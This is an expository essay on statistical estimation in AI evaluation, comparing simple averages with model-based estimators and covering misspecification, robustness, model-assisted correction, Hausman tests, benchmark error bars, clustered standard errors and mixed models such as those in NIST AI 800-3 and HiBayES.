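# Simple and Model-Based Estimates in the Evaluation of AI Behaviour

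## Simple and model-based estimates, and what each assumes

Evaluations of AI systems measure how a system behaves, such as how often a chatbot answers wrongly or helps with a request it should refuse. Evaluators can rarely observe all of this behaviour, so most published figures are estimates from a sample. A simple estimate is calculated directly from the observed outcomes, usually by averaging them over a random sample, and needs few assumptions. For a model-based estimate, the evaluator fits a statistical or learned model to the data and reports the estimate it produces. This is typically more precise for the same number of observations, but it is valid only as far as the model's assumptions hold.

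Statisticians and econometricians worked out most of the trade-off between simple and model-based estimates from 1960 to the early 1980s, for problems unrelated to AI. Their results apply almost unchanged to evaluating AI behaviour, and a small example can show them.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has 5,000 test prompts and wants to know the share, p, on which its system fails. This share is the estimand, the quantity an evaluator tries to learn. Human scoring is slow, so people score 100 prompts drawn at random and find 20 failures. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at the estimand. Here the rule is to take the share of failures in the sample, which gives an estimate of 20/100 = 0.20.

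A different random draw of 100 prompts would have produced a somewhat different figure. The variance of an estimator measures how much it varies across such draws, and for the average of n pass/fail scores it equals p(1 − p)/n. Substituting 0.20 for p gives a variance of 0.16/100 = 0.0016, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.04. (Drawing without replacement from only 5,000 prompts lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.0396, but the calculations below ignore this correction.) The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.12 to 0.28. Its coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains p, which here is close to 95%. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average over repeated studies and the estimand. The simple average is unbiased because every prompt has the same chance of entering the sample.

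An interval from 0.12 to 0.28 is wide, and the developer may have other information. Suppose it kept records of how several older systems did on all 5,000 prompts. It could then fit an item response model, a tool from educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty:

P(system i passes prompt j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the ability of system i, bⱼ is the difficulty of prompt j, and aⱼ is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time. If aⱼ = 1, a system one unit more able passes 73% of the time. The evaluator estimates the difficulties and slopes from the older systems, estimates the new system's ability from its 100 scores, and then averages its predicted chance of failure over all 5,000 prompts.

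The model-based estimator improves on the plain average by adjusting for the difficulty of the prompts that happen to be sampled. If the 100 sampled prompts are harder than the rest, the plain average comes out too high. An estimator with less variance for the same amount of data is more efficient. This example assumes that the model-based estimator has half the variance of the plain average, 0.08/n instead of 0.16/n. The developer would have to pay for twice as many human scores to get the same variance with the plain average.

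In return, the model-based estimate depends on several assumptions. A single number must capture what a system can do, the logistic curve must have roughly the right shape, and prompts that were hard for the older systems must be hard for the new one. The last assumption is false if the developer trained the new system heavily on one family of prompts. Such a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the process that produced the data is called misspecification. Suppose that here it biases the model-based estimates by 0.03, so that they centre on 0.23 when the true value is 0.20.

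### Where the two estimators break even

To compare an estimator that is noisy with one that is biased, it helps to have a single measure of error. The standard choice is the mean squared error, the average of (p̂ − p)² over repeated studies, where p̂ is the estimate. Write m for the average value of p̂. Then p̂ − p = (p̂ − m) + (m − p), and squaring gives

(p̂ − m)² + 2(p̂ − m)(m − p) + (m − p)².

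Over repeated studies the middle term averages to zero, because p̂ − m does and m − p is a constant. What remains is

mean squared error = variance + bias².

For the simple average this is 0.16/n. For the model-based estimator it is 0.08/n + 0.03², or 0.08/n + 0.0009. The two are equal when 0.08/n = 0.0009, at about 89 prompts. Below that number the biased model gives the better estimate on average, and above it the plain average does. Taking the square root puts the error back on the scale of a failure rate:

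| Prompts scored | Typical error, simple average | Typical error, model-based | Coverage of the model's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 92% |
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 81% |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 44% |

The break-even point equals the variance saved per observation divided by the squared bias, so it is very sensitive to the bias. A bias of 0.01 would move it to 800 prompts, and a bias of 0.06 would move it to 22. Choosing between the two estimators is difficult mostly because the evaluator usually does not know the bias.

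The last column of the table is arguably more worrying than the errors. At 400 prompts, the model-based estimator has a standard error of 0.014, and its bias of 0.03 is 2.12 times that. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors to each side therefore contains the true value only when random error offsets the bias by at least 0.16 standard errors, which happens in about 44% of studies. Collecting more data lowers that percentage, because the interval narrows while the bias stays the same.

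Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, reviews ways to repair such intervals. The most direct adds an upper limit on the bias to the usual margin. If the developer could defend 0.03 as that limit, the model's margin at 400 prompts would be 0.058, compared with 0.039 for the simple average. At 100 prompts it would be 0.085, compared with 0.078. A tighter version uses the fact that a bias cannot push the estimate up and down at once, and reduces the 0.085 to 0.077. So at 100 prompts, a model-based interval that allows for bias is about as wide as the interval from the simple average.

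Ignoring bias sometimes does less damage than this. Armstrong's review covers local linear regression, which fits a straight line only to observations near the point of interest. When the analyst chooses the size of that neighbourhood well, intervals that ignore the bias still cover the truth 92.1% of the time, and replacing 1.96 with 2.18 restores 95% coverage. The neighbourhood shrinks as data accumulate, so the bias falls along with the standard error, whereas nothing reduces the bias in the running example.

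### What a misspecified fit converges to

The evaluator in the example would probably fit the item response model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Formally, it picks the β that maximises the average of log f(yᵢ; β), where f(y; β) is the probability that the model assigns to an outcome y. As the sample grows, this average approaches its expected value under the true process g. Maximising that expected value is the same as minimising

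KL(g, f) = E[log g(Y)] − E[log f(Y; β)],

where E is the average under g, because the first term does not involve β. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one. If the model is correct, some β brings it to zero. If the model is wrong, the fit settles on the β that makes it as small as possible.

Peter Huber analysed maximum likelihood estimation with a misspecified model in 1967, and Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) is the standard treatment in econometrics. White concluded that the estimator converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity of interest, and that the usual significance tests are no longer valid. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes the limit as the best approximation to the truth, not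 the truth itself. "Best" here means smallest in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which need not match what the evaluator cares about.

A model whose assumptions are wrong can estimate one quantity correctly and another badly. Suppose a third of the prompts are short, a third medium and a third long, with failure rates of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. An evaluator fits a logistic curve, which assumes that the chance of failure only rises or only falls with length. The best such curve is flat at 0.20, and more data will not change it. This equals the overall failure rate, since the three rates average to 0.20, but it is twice the true rate for long prompts.

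Armstrong's less contrived example uses a method for measuring the effect of a policy that applies only above some cutoff. The analyst fits one straight line on each side of the cutoff and takes the jump between them as the effect. In Armstrong's simulation the true relationship is a smooth curve with no jump, yet the fitted lines give an effect of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096. An analyst who trusted the model would report a large effect, about four standard errors from zero.

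Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations*, object to using "bias" to mean misspecification. If the analyst declares the best approximation within the model to be the target, then the fit estimates the right quantity by definition, and misspecification shows up as extra sampling variability, which suitable ("sandwich") standard errors can account for. They also think that misspecification is often undetectable, and sometimes harmless for the purpose at hand. The flat curve, for example, is harmless to someone who wants only the overall rate. But an evaluator who has promised a failure rate has already chosen the target. Armstrong's point applies here: the best approximation may bear no clear relation to the quantity the analyst set out to measure, and a better standard error around it does not help.

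### Tukey's example, and two meanings of robustness

Even the claim that one estimator is more efficient than another depends on a model, and John Tukey showed in 1960 that a small change in the model can overturn it. He compared two estimators of the spread of measurements: the standard deviation, which squares each distance from the centre, and the mean deviation, which averages the distances without squaring them. When the data follow a normal distribution exactly, the standard deviation is better. The mean deviation is 88% as efficient, so it needs about 14% more observations to be equally precise.

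Tukey then let a small share ε of the observations come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation:

F = (1 − ε) N(0, 1) + ε N(0, 9).

Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, recalculated the value of ε at which the standard deviation and the mean deviation are equally efficient and got 0.00175. Fewer than two such observations in a thousand cancel the standard deviation's advantage, and any more make the mean deviation more efficient. Tukey's printed figure was 0.008, which Stigler (2010) repeats. By Gerstenberger and Vogel's variances, the mean deviation is already about 35% more efficient at 0.008. So few observations have this much effect because the precision of a standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the distances, and tripling a distance multiplies its fourth power by 81.

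An analyst could not expect to notice the problem from the data, because a sample with so little contamination is practically indistinguishable from a normally distributed one. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes Tukey's conclusion that the practical worry is "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", because analysts notice large departures anyway.

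Much of the work that followed Tukey's paper dealt with outliers, and many people came to use "robust" to mean that a few stray values cannot move the estimate far. This matters for measurements without natural limits, such as the time or money an AI agent spends on a task, because one extreme value can change the average by any amount. In 1964, Huber proposed an estimator that limits the influence of any observation beyond a chosen distance from the centre.

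When scores are pass/fail, each is 0 or 1, so one wrong score among 100 moves the average by only 0.01. Outlier-resistant estimates can even mislead here. The median of 80 passes and 20 failures is a pass, which would make the estimated failure rate zero, and a rule that discards the most extreme fifth of the scores could remove every failure.

Misspecification, however, can harm estimates from pass/fail data as much as estimates from any other kind. In the running example, all 100 scores may be correct and none may look odd, yet the model-based estimate is still off by 0.03 because the assumed difficulties do not fit the new system. For this kind of data, the useful sense of robustness is how little an estimate worsens when its assumptions fail. Bonhomme and Weidner (2018), in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, similarly distinguish errors in particular parts of a model,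 which they study, from the contaminated data that motivated most of robust statistics. Protecting against one problem can also weaken protection against the other. Buja and colleagues point out that the standard errors that remain valid when the model is wrong are themselves sensitive to outliers and heavy tails.

### Correcting a model with a random sample

The comparison so far has treated the average and the model as rivals. Survey statisticians have long combined them in what they call a model-assisted estimator. Let f(x) be a model's predicted chance of failure on prompt x, let y be 1 for an observed failure and 0 for a pass, and let N be the number of prompts in the full set. The estimate is

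p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ), over all N prompts, + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), over the n sampled prompts.

The first part is the average prediction over the whole set. The second is the model's average error, or residual, on the random sample. Suppose the predictions average 0.23 over all 5,000 prompts and 0.24 over the 100 that people scored, where the observed failure rate was 0.20. The average residual is 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, and the estimate is 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19. This is 0.01 below the observed rate because the model predicts a slightly higher failure rate for the sampled prompts than for the full set.

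The estimate is unbiased even when the model is bad, provided that the evaluator settles on f before drawing the sample. Each of the 5,000 prompts then has a definite residual y − f(x), although people will observe only 100 of them. The average over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the full set, so the expected value of the second part is

(1/N) Σ yⱼ − (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ).

Adding the first part cancels the predictions and leaves (1/N) Σ yⱼ, which is p. This holds whether or not f is accurate. A model whose predictions are all too high by 0.03 gives exactly the same estimate as one without that error.

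A poor model costs precision instead. The variance is roughly that of the residuals divided by n, and the variance of the residuals is

Var(y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(y, f).

If good predictions reduce the variance per observation from 0.16 to 0.08, the standard error at 100 prompts falls from 0.040 to 0.028. This matches the standard error of the model-based estimator, without its bias. If the predictions have a variance of 0.04 and are unrelated to the actual failures, the variance per observation rises to 0.20 and the standard error to 0.045, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the model. With very few scores, the correction can also be too noisy to be worth making. For example, if the predictions reduce the residual variance only to 0.15, the mean squared error at 20 prompts is 0.0075, compared with 0.0049 for the purely model-based estimator, including its bias.

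The proviso about timing matters because an evaluator who fits f to the same 100 scores will get residuals that are too small, since f has already adapted to those scores. In the extreme case, f reproduces every score, the correction is zero, and the estimate is the same as the uncorrected model's. With a less flexible model, the remaining bias is small and shrinks as the sample grows. The evaluator can avoid most of this bias by fitting f on one part of the sample and computing residuals on another. Prediction-powered inference and augmented inverse propensity weighting, two methods now common in AI evaluation, both add a residual-based correction to a model's predictions.

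Econometricians have also looked for estimators that deliberately accept some bias. Bonhomme and Weidner likewise start from the model's estimate and add a sample average, but they choose the correction to minimise the worst mean squared error over every process within a distance of the model that the researcher specifies. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) is more favourable to using the model's estimate unchanged. Under its criterion, which takes the worst case but discounts processes far from the model, ordinary maximum likelihood remains the best choice for squared error when the researcher has no further restrictions to impose on how the model might be wrong. With certain additional restrictions on the behaviour of sample averages, the best rule adjusts the maximum-likelihood estimate in proportion to those averages. The case for correcting a model therefore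 seems to depend a good deal on having another source of information to trust, and a random sample of correct scores is about the best such source an evaluator can have.

### Testing the gap

An evaluator who has both estimates can compare them. Kaido, in *Discussion*, lists Jerry Hausman's 1978 test as the textbook check for models that have both an efficient and a robust estimator. If the model is right, the two estimates should differ only by chance, so a large gap is evidence of misspecification.

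To say how large, the test needs the variance of the gap. If the model is correct and its estimator is fully efficient, the error in that estimator must be uncorrelated with the gap. Otherwise the analyst could add some multiple of the gap to the estimate and reduce its variance, and an efficient estimator leaves no room for that. It follows that the variance of the gap is simply the difference between the two variances, and the test statistic is

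z = (model-based estimate − simple estimate) / √(variance of simple − variance of model-based).

Suppose the gap in the running example is 0.03. With 100 prompts, the denominator is √(0.0016 − 0.0008) = 0.028 and z is about 1.1, well below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 400 prompts, the denominator is 0.014 and z is about 2.1, just above the threshold.

The observed gap will vary from study to study. With a true bias of 0.03, the test would reject the model in about 19% of studies with 100 prompts and 56% of those with 400. Reaching 80% takes roughly 700 prompts. The average becomes the better choice at 89 prompts, but the test doesn't have a 50% chance of detecting the bias until about 340. Between those two sizes, the model is the worse choice and the test will probably not show it. At 100 prompts, for example, an evaluator who kept the model unless the test rejected it would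 keep it in about four out of five studies.

Kaido notes that a non-significant result does not show that a model is correct, and that a significant one gives little guidance on how to fix it. Kaido also reports that economists rarely include such tests in recent empirical work, and these limitations may be among the reasons. Armstrong adds that in many problems a specification test can put a lower bound on the misspecification but not an upper bound. An evaluator with a proper random sample can do better, because the gap is then a direct estimate of the bias. At 400 prompts, a gap of 0.03 gives a 95% interval for the bias from about 0.002 to 0.058. At 100 prompts, the interval runs from −0.025 to 0.085, which includes both zero and a bias nearly three times the one supposed here.

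Huber reports less formal advice from Tukey, who said it is proper to run a classical and a robust method side by side routinely and to worry only when their results differ by enough to matter. When they do, the analyst should think hard.

### What the simple average assumes

All of these comparisons assume that the simple estimate is sound, which requires that the sample is random, that it comes from the population of interest, and that the scores are correct. Andrews and colleagues list ways in which even a difference between two group averages in a randomised trial can go wrong. The people in the trial may differ from the people the policy will affect, or recruitment through friends may make the observations dependent on one another. The same problems can arise with prompts. If the developer collected its 5,000 prompts from last year's users, a random sample of them estimates the failure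 rate for last year's users. Scoring more of those prompts will not show whether next year's users will ask similar things.

Missing scores can bias an estimate even when the prompts were sampled at random. Suppose people could not agree on 10 of the 100 prompts and found 18 failures among the other 90. The average over the scored prompts is still 0.20, but this is a fair estimate only if the 10 disputed prompts resemble the rest, and they may well be unusual. Armstrong describes the cautious alternative, developed by Charles Manski around 1990, which is to count all the missing outcomes first as passes and then as failures. This gives a range from 0.18 to 0.28, before allowing for sampling error. The width of the range equals the share of scores that are missing, regardless of the sample size.

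Wrong scores have a similar effect. If scorers miss one failure in ten and wrongly mark one pass in twenty as a failure, a true failure rate of 0.20 becomes an expected rate of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22. A larger sample does not remove the extra 0.02. A model fitted to the same scores will have much the same error, and so will a model-assisted estimate. Hausman's test cannot detect an error common to two estimates, because it uses only the difference between them, where the shared error cancels out.

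## Error bars on a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its headline figure is usually mean accuracy, the share that a system answers correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that most developers published such scores without a margin of error and proposed a standard way to add one. The method assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of similar questions, so the score estimates the system's mean accuracy over that population. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent question scores is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of a single score. For right/wrong scores, this justifies the interval from the running example, with a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n) for an average score s over n questions. For example, a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard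 error of 0.7 points.

The interval needs a large n and independent questions, and many benchmarks lack one or the other.

### Short benchmarks and scores near 100%

If a system answers all 30 questions correctly, s(1 − s) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a system with a true accuracy of 90% would produce this result about 4% of the time. With 29 correct answers, the interval runs from 90% to 103%.

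The trouble is that the formula uses the observed score to estimate the noise, so a sample that happens to contain no errors also appears to contain no noise. The exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson avoids this by including every accuracy at which a result at least this extreme has a 2.5% chance or more. For 30 correct answers, the lower limit solves p³⁰ = 0.025, which gives 88.4%. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the noise separately for each candidate accuracy p. It includes every p for which

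|s − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

and here it runs from 88.6% to 100%. A Bayesian analyst who starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely ends up, after k correct answers out of n, with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. Its middle 95% runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. Away from the extremes, the choice matters little. For the 20 failures in 100 prompts of the running example, Wilson's interval is 0.13 to 0.29, compared with 0.12 to 0.28.

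Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to test how often different intervals contain a model's true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, nominal 95% central-limit intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on shorter benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95%, while the exact interval was somewhat too wide.

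The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all accuracies, and most of it comes from accuracies near 0% and 100%. If a system fails 2% of the time, about 13% of 100-question samples will contain no failures, and each of those gives the zero-width interval. Coverage is then about 87%, compared with 93% for a system that fails 20% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a comparison of methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, also reports worst-case coverage, because a good summary score can hide cases like this.

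The Beta interval also had an advantage in the main simulation, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. This guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulation with systems that mostly do well or mostly do badly, and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the central-limit intervals. Wilson's interval needs no prior and takes one line of code, so it is probably the easiest default for a single score.

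### Questions that share a source

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between two scores on the same passage. The total score on a passage with m questions has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The variance of the average over all n questions is therefore

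(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the bracketed term the design effect. With 1,000 questions in 100 passages of ten and a correlation of 0.3, it equals 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the true standard error is √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times the naive one. At a score of 80%, the margin of error grows from 2.5 points to 4.8, and the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 270 independent ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the extra variance from the scores themselves:

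SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions within the same cluster. The products are mostly positive when questions on the same passage tend to succeed or fail together. In results from Anthropic's systems, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the naive one on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, and 3.05 times on DROP, which has about 16. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times, implying a correlation of about 0.28. Tests of harmful behaviour can have the same structure. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, uses 600 requests that its developers derived from 60 originals, and it reports both naive and clustered intervals.

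Clustered errors also depend on a central-limit argument, but the sample size that matters is the number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school maths problems with many variants of each template. When Qiu took 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points across repeated draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points. The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of clustered errors, raised coverage in the second case only to 85%. In the extreme case of 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, the interval from this method never contained the true score, because there was only one cluster to resample.

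Borrowing the correlation from other data worked better. A pilot on 15 unrelated questions gave ρ = 0.74, and Qiu widened the naive interval by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples. The correction is a small step towards a model-based estimate, since it assumes that the new problems cluster about as strongly as the pilot's.

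### Comparing two systems

Suppose system A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and system B answers 770. If an evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the 3-point gap is 1.8 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6. But both systems answered the same questions, and those that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. As with the residuals in a model-assisted estimate, this shared variation cancels out of the difference. If A alone is right on 80 questions, B alone is right on 50, and the two are both right or both wrong on the other 870, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. The 95% interval then runs from 0.8 to 5.2, entirely above zero, which is evidence in A's favour. This calculation requires the evaluator to keep the question-level results, but it needs no new assumption.

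Small gaps between two systems' scores still take many questions to detect. Miller calculates that an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true 3-point gap 80% of the time, if the evaluator knows each system's exact chance of success on each question. If each system instead answers each question only once, Miller's formula gives about 3,900.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a paired analysis to the top ten systems on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the subjects are treated as clusters, the test is too short to separate five or six of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking. This is perhaps too pessimistic, because clusters add uncertainty only if a repeat of the evaluation would contain different ones, and a repeat of MMLU-Pro would presumably have the same 14 subjects. Qiu treated combinations of subject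 and difficulty level as clusters in another maths benchmark and found that the design-effect formula fitted fairly well, but the extra variance disappeared when Qiu held the mix of subjects and levels fixed.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Error bars also depend on whether a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), starts from this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty differs.

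The reason is that a system can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Let each question have its own chance of success, and let μ and σ² now be the mean and variance of those chances across the population of questions. If the system answers each of n questions k times, the variance of its average score, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) sets it out, is

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n.

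The first term comes from luck in answering and shrinks with more answers per question. The second comes from luck in which questions the benchmark contains and shrinks only with more questions. The second term drops out for benchmark accuracy, because every repeat of the benchmark would use the same questions. The table shows the effect for 200 questions whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

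| Answers per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.020 |

The usual formula gives 0.035 here. This value is correct for the generalized accuracy of a system that answers once, but too large for benchmark accuracy.

According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), the fixed benchmark is the right target for reporting a result on a published test, comparing two systems on the same problems or auditing a fixed collection, and the population is the right target when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. The choice can change a conclusion, since two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

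### The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a tool that is standard in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In its basic form, such a model sets

P(system i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αᵢ + uⱼ))), with uⱼ ~ N(0, τ²).

This is the item response curve with all slopes equal and −uⱼ as the difficulty. The last part adds the assumption that the question effects come from a normal distribution with variance τ². An analyst who has estimated αᵢ and τ can average the curve over that distribution to get generalized accuracy, which covers even questions that nobody has written. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects (αᵢ) with random ones (uⱼ).

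The report applies this approach to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). A chart in NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the plain average with the usual formula gives much wider intervals than a valid method that uses repeated answers. For generalized accuracy, the plain average gives the widest intervals, averaging over repeated answers gives narrower ones, and the mixed model gives the narrowest. All three methods give similar estimates.

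Only the last reduction comes from modelling. The one before it comes from collecting more answers, which also helps evaluators who don't fit a model.

The model can give a more precise estimate than the plain average from the same answers, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a system is right half the time on average, and repeated answers have revealed its exact chance of success on every question. If the logistic curve is replaced with the similar cumulative normal curve, and r = τ²/(1 + τ²), the plain average has variance arcsin(r)/(2πn) and the estimate from the fitted normal distribution has variance r/(2πn). The model's variance is about 5% lower if τ = 1, and about 20% lower if τ = 3, when the system is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions. The reduction cannot exceed 1 − 2/π, or 36%, which would shorten the interval by a fifth. All of the reduction comes from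 assuming normality, which lets the analyst calculate the average accuracy from two estimated numbers instead of averaging the observed success rates.

The model also assumes that questions are independent draws from one population and that repeated answers to a question are independent. In its basic form, it assumes that each question has the same difficulty for every system, so that systems differ only in ability. NIST claims greater efficiency for the models provided they are well specified, and notes that they offer some ways to check this.

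The variance components can show an evaluator what data to add. A set of systems averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task. Answers to the same question varied more on the logic task, because the two components in the variance formula above sum to μ − μ², which is about 0.14 for both tasks. An evaluator with money to spare should therefore write more table questions and collect more answers to the logic questions. NIST used the same decomposition to compare languages on Global-MMLU Lite.

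On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated question effects showed that chemistry was harder for the 22 systems than physics or biology. These effects also had little relation to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. The labels may describe what is hard for people but not for systems, or they may be poor even for people. A plain average over the benchmark would not show either result.

### Partial pooling and HiBayES

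Mixed models can also share information between evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. It is meant particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

The central idea is partial pooling. The analyst assumes that a system's true scores on related evaluations vary around a common mean, and moves each observed score towards that mean by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. If an observed score has sampling variance v and the true scores have variance t, the estimate is approximately

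w × (observed score) + (1 − w) × (common mean), with w = t/(t + v).

Suppose a system passes 12 of 20 tasks in one evaluation, and its true scores on related evaluations average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The sampling variance is v = 0.24/20 = 0.012, the variance of the true scores is t = 0.08² = 0.0064, and the weight on the observed score is w = t/(t + v) = 0.35, so the estimate moves from 0.60 to 0.70. With 500 tasks and the same observed score, w would be 0.93 and the estimate 0.61.

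Partial pooling reduces the variance considerably but adds bias when an evaluation is unusual. In the 20-task example, the pooled estimate has the smaller mean squared error as long as the true score is within about 0.16 (two standard deviations) of the common mean. Most evaluations will fall within that range, but the exceptions may be the ones a safety evaluator is looking for, such as an evaluation of the one kind of request on which an otherwise careful system misbehaves.

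*HiBayES* compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A conventional t-test gives t = 27.3 for the difference between the two domains. The hierarchical model estimates scores of 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). *HiBayES* concludes that the conventional error bars are too narrow, but those bars show one standard error, while the model's intervals cover 95%. Multiplying the conventional standard errors by 1.96 gives intervals of 0.44 to 0.50 and 0.83 to 0.85, so the two methods agree almost exactly, as they should with thousands of observations.

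The example therefore does not test the claim about small samples. But its prior, the distribution the analyst assumes before seeing data, suggests that the choice of model could strongly affect estimates from small samples. The prior sets the typical spread between domains at 0.1 on the logit scale, where the logit of p is log(p/(1 − p)). The two observed scores are about 1.8 apart on that scale. With the same scores but only 20 answers per domain, a rough calculation puts the estimates for coding and reasoning both near 64%, only a few points apart. An analyst could choose a wider prior, but two domains provide little evidence of how much domains vary in general. Partial pooling seems more convincing with a dozen related evaluations than with two.

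### When the questions do not fit the model

Normality is the assumption most likely to be wrong. In another *HiBayES* example, four systems attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten repeats per task. The success rate on most tasks was 0 or 1. A normal distribution with a large τ can also produce extreme rates, but it can't describe tasks that fall into two separate groups.

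For example, a system might have a 95% chance of success on 70% of questions and a 5% chance on the rest, which gives a true accuracy of 0.68. If repeated answers have revealed these chances, a model that uses the cumulative normal curve and the best-fitting normal distribution of question effects implies an accuracy of 0.64. With 200 questions, the plain average has a standard error of 0.029, so the model's bias of 0.04 is larger than the error the model was meant to reduce. Fitting the model to one answer per question would avoid this bias, because a single system's right/wrong answers would then provide only an overall success rate, which the model can match.

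Confidence intervals can also cover the true value less often than their nominal level. *Asymptotic Theory for Restricted Maximum Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2026) includes simulations of count data in which the random effects follow a mixture distribution instead of a normal one. Nominal 95% intervals covered the model's intercept 87–88% of the time, and the usual interval for the variance of the random effects covered the true variance only 61–73% of the time. The simulations used few groups, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

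A modeller can respond by checking the fit and changing the model. For GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues compared an ordinary binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which lets success rates cluster near 0 and 1. The beta-binomial model had clearly better estimated accuracy on new data. Being able to make such checks is an advantage of an explicit model, but a better fit than one alternative does not establish that the remaining bias is small.

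A second objection is that benchmark questions are not a random sample from any population. People write them, collect them from exams or generate them from templates, and then filter them, often to keep the hard ones. Psychometricians face the same difficulty. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) fits a random-effects model to 889 datasets but acknowledges that "There is no probability sampling step". It justifies the model on the grounds that separating real variation from estimation noise requires assuming some distribution. It limits any wider claim to the kind of instruments that reach a public data repository. A similarly limited claim for a benchmark would cover questions that similar authors would write and keep by similar methods, which may be very different from what users ask.

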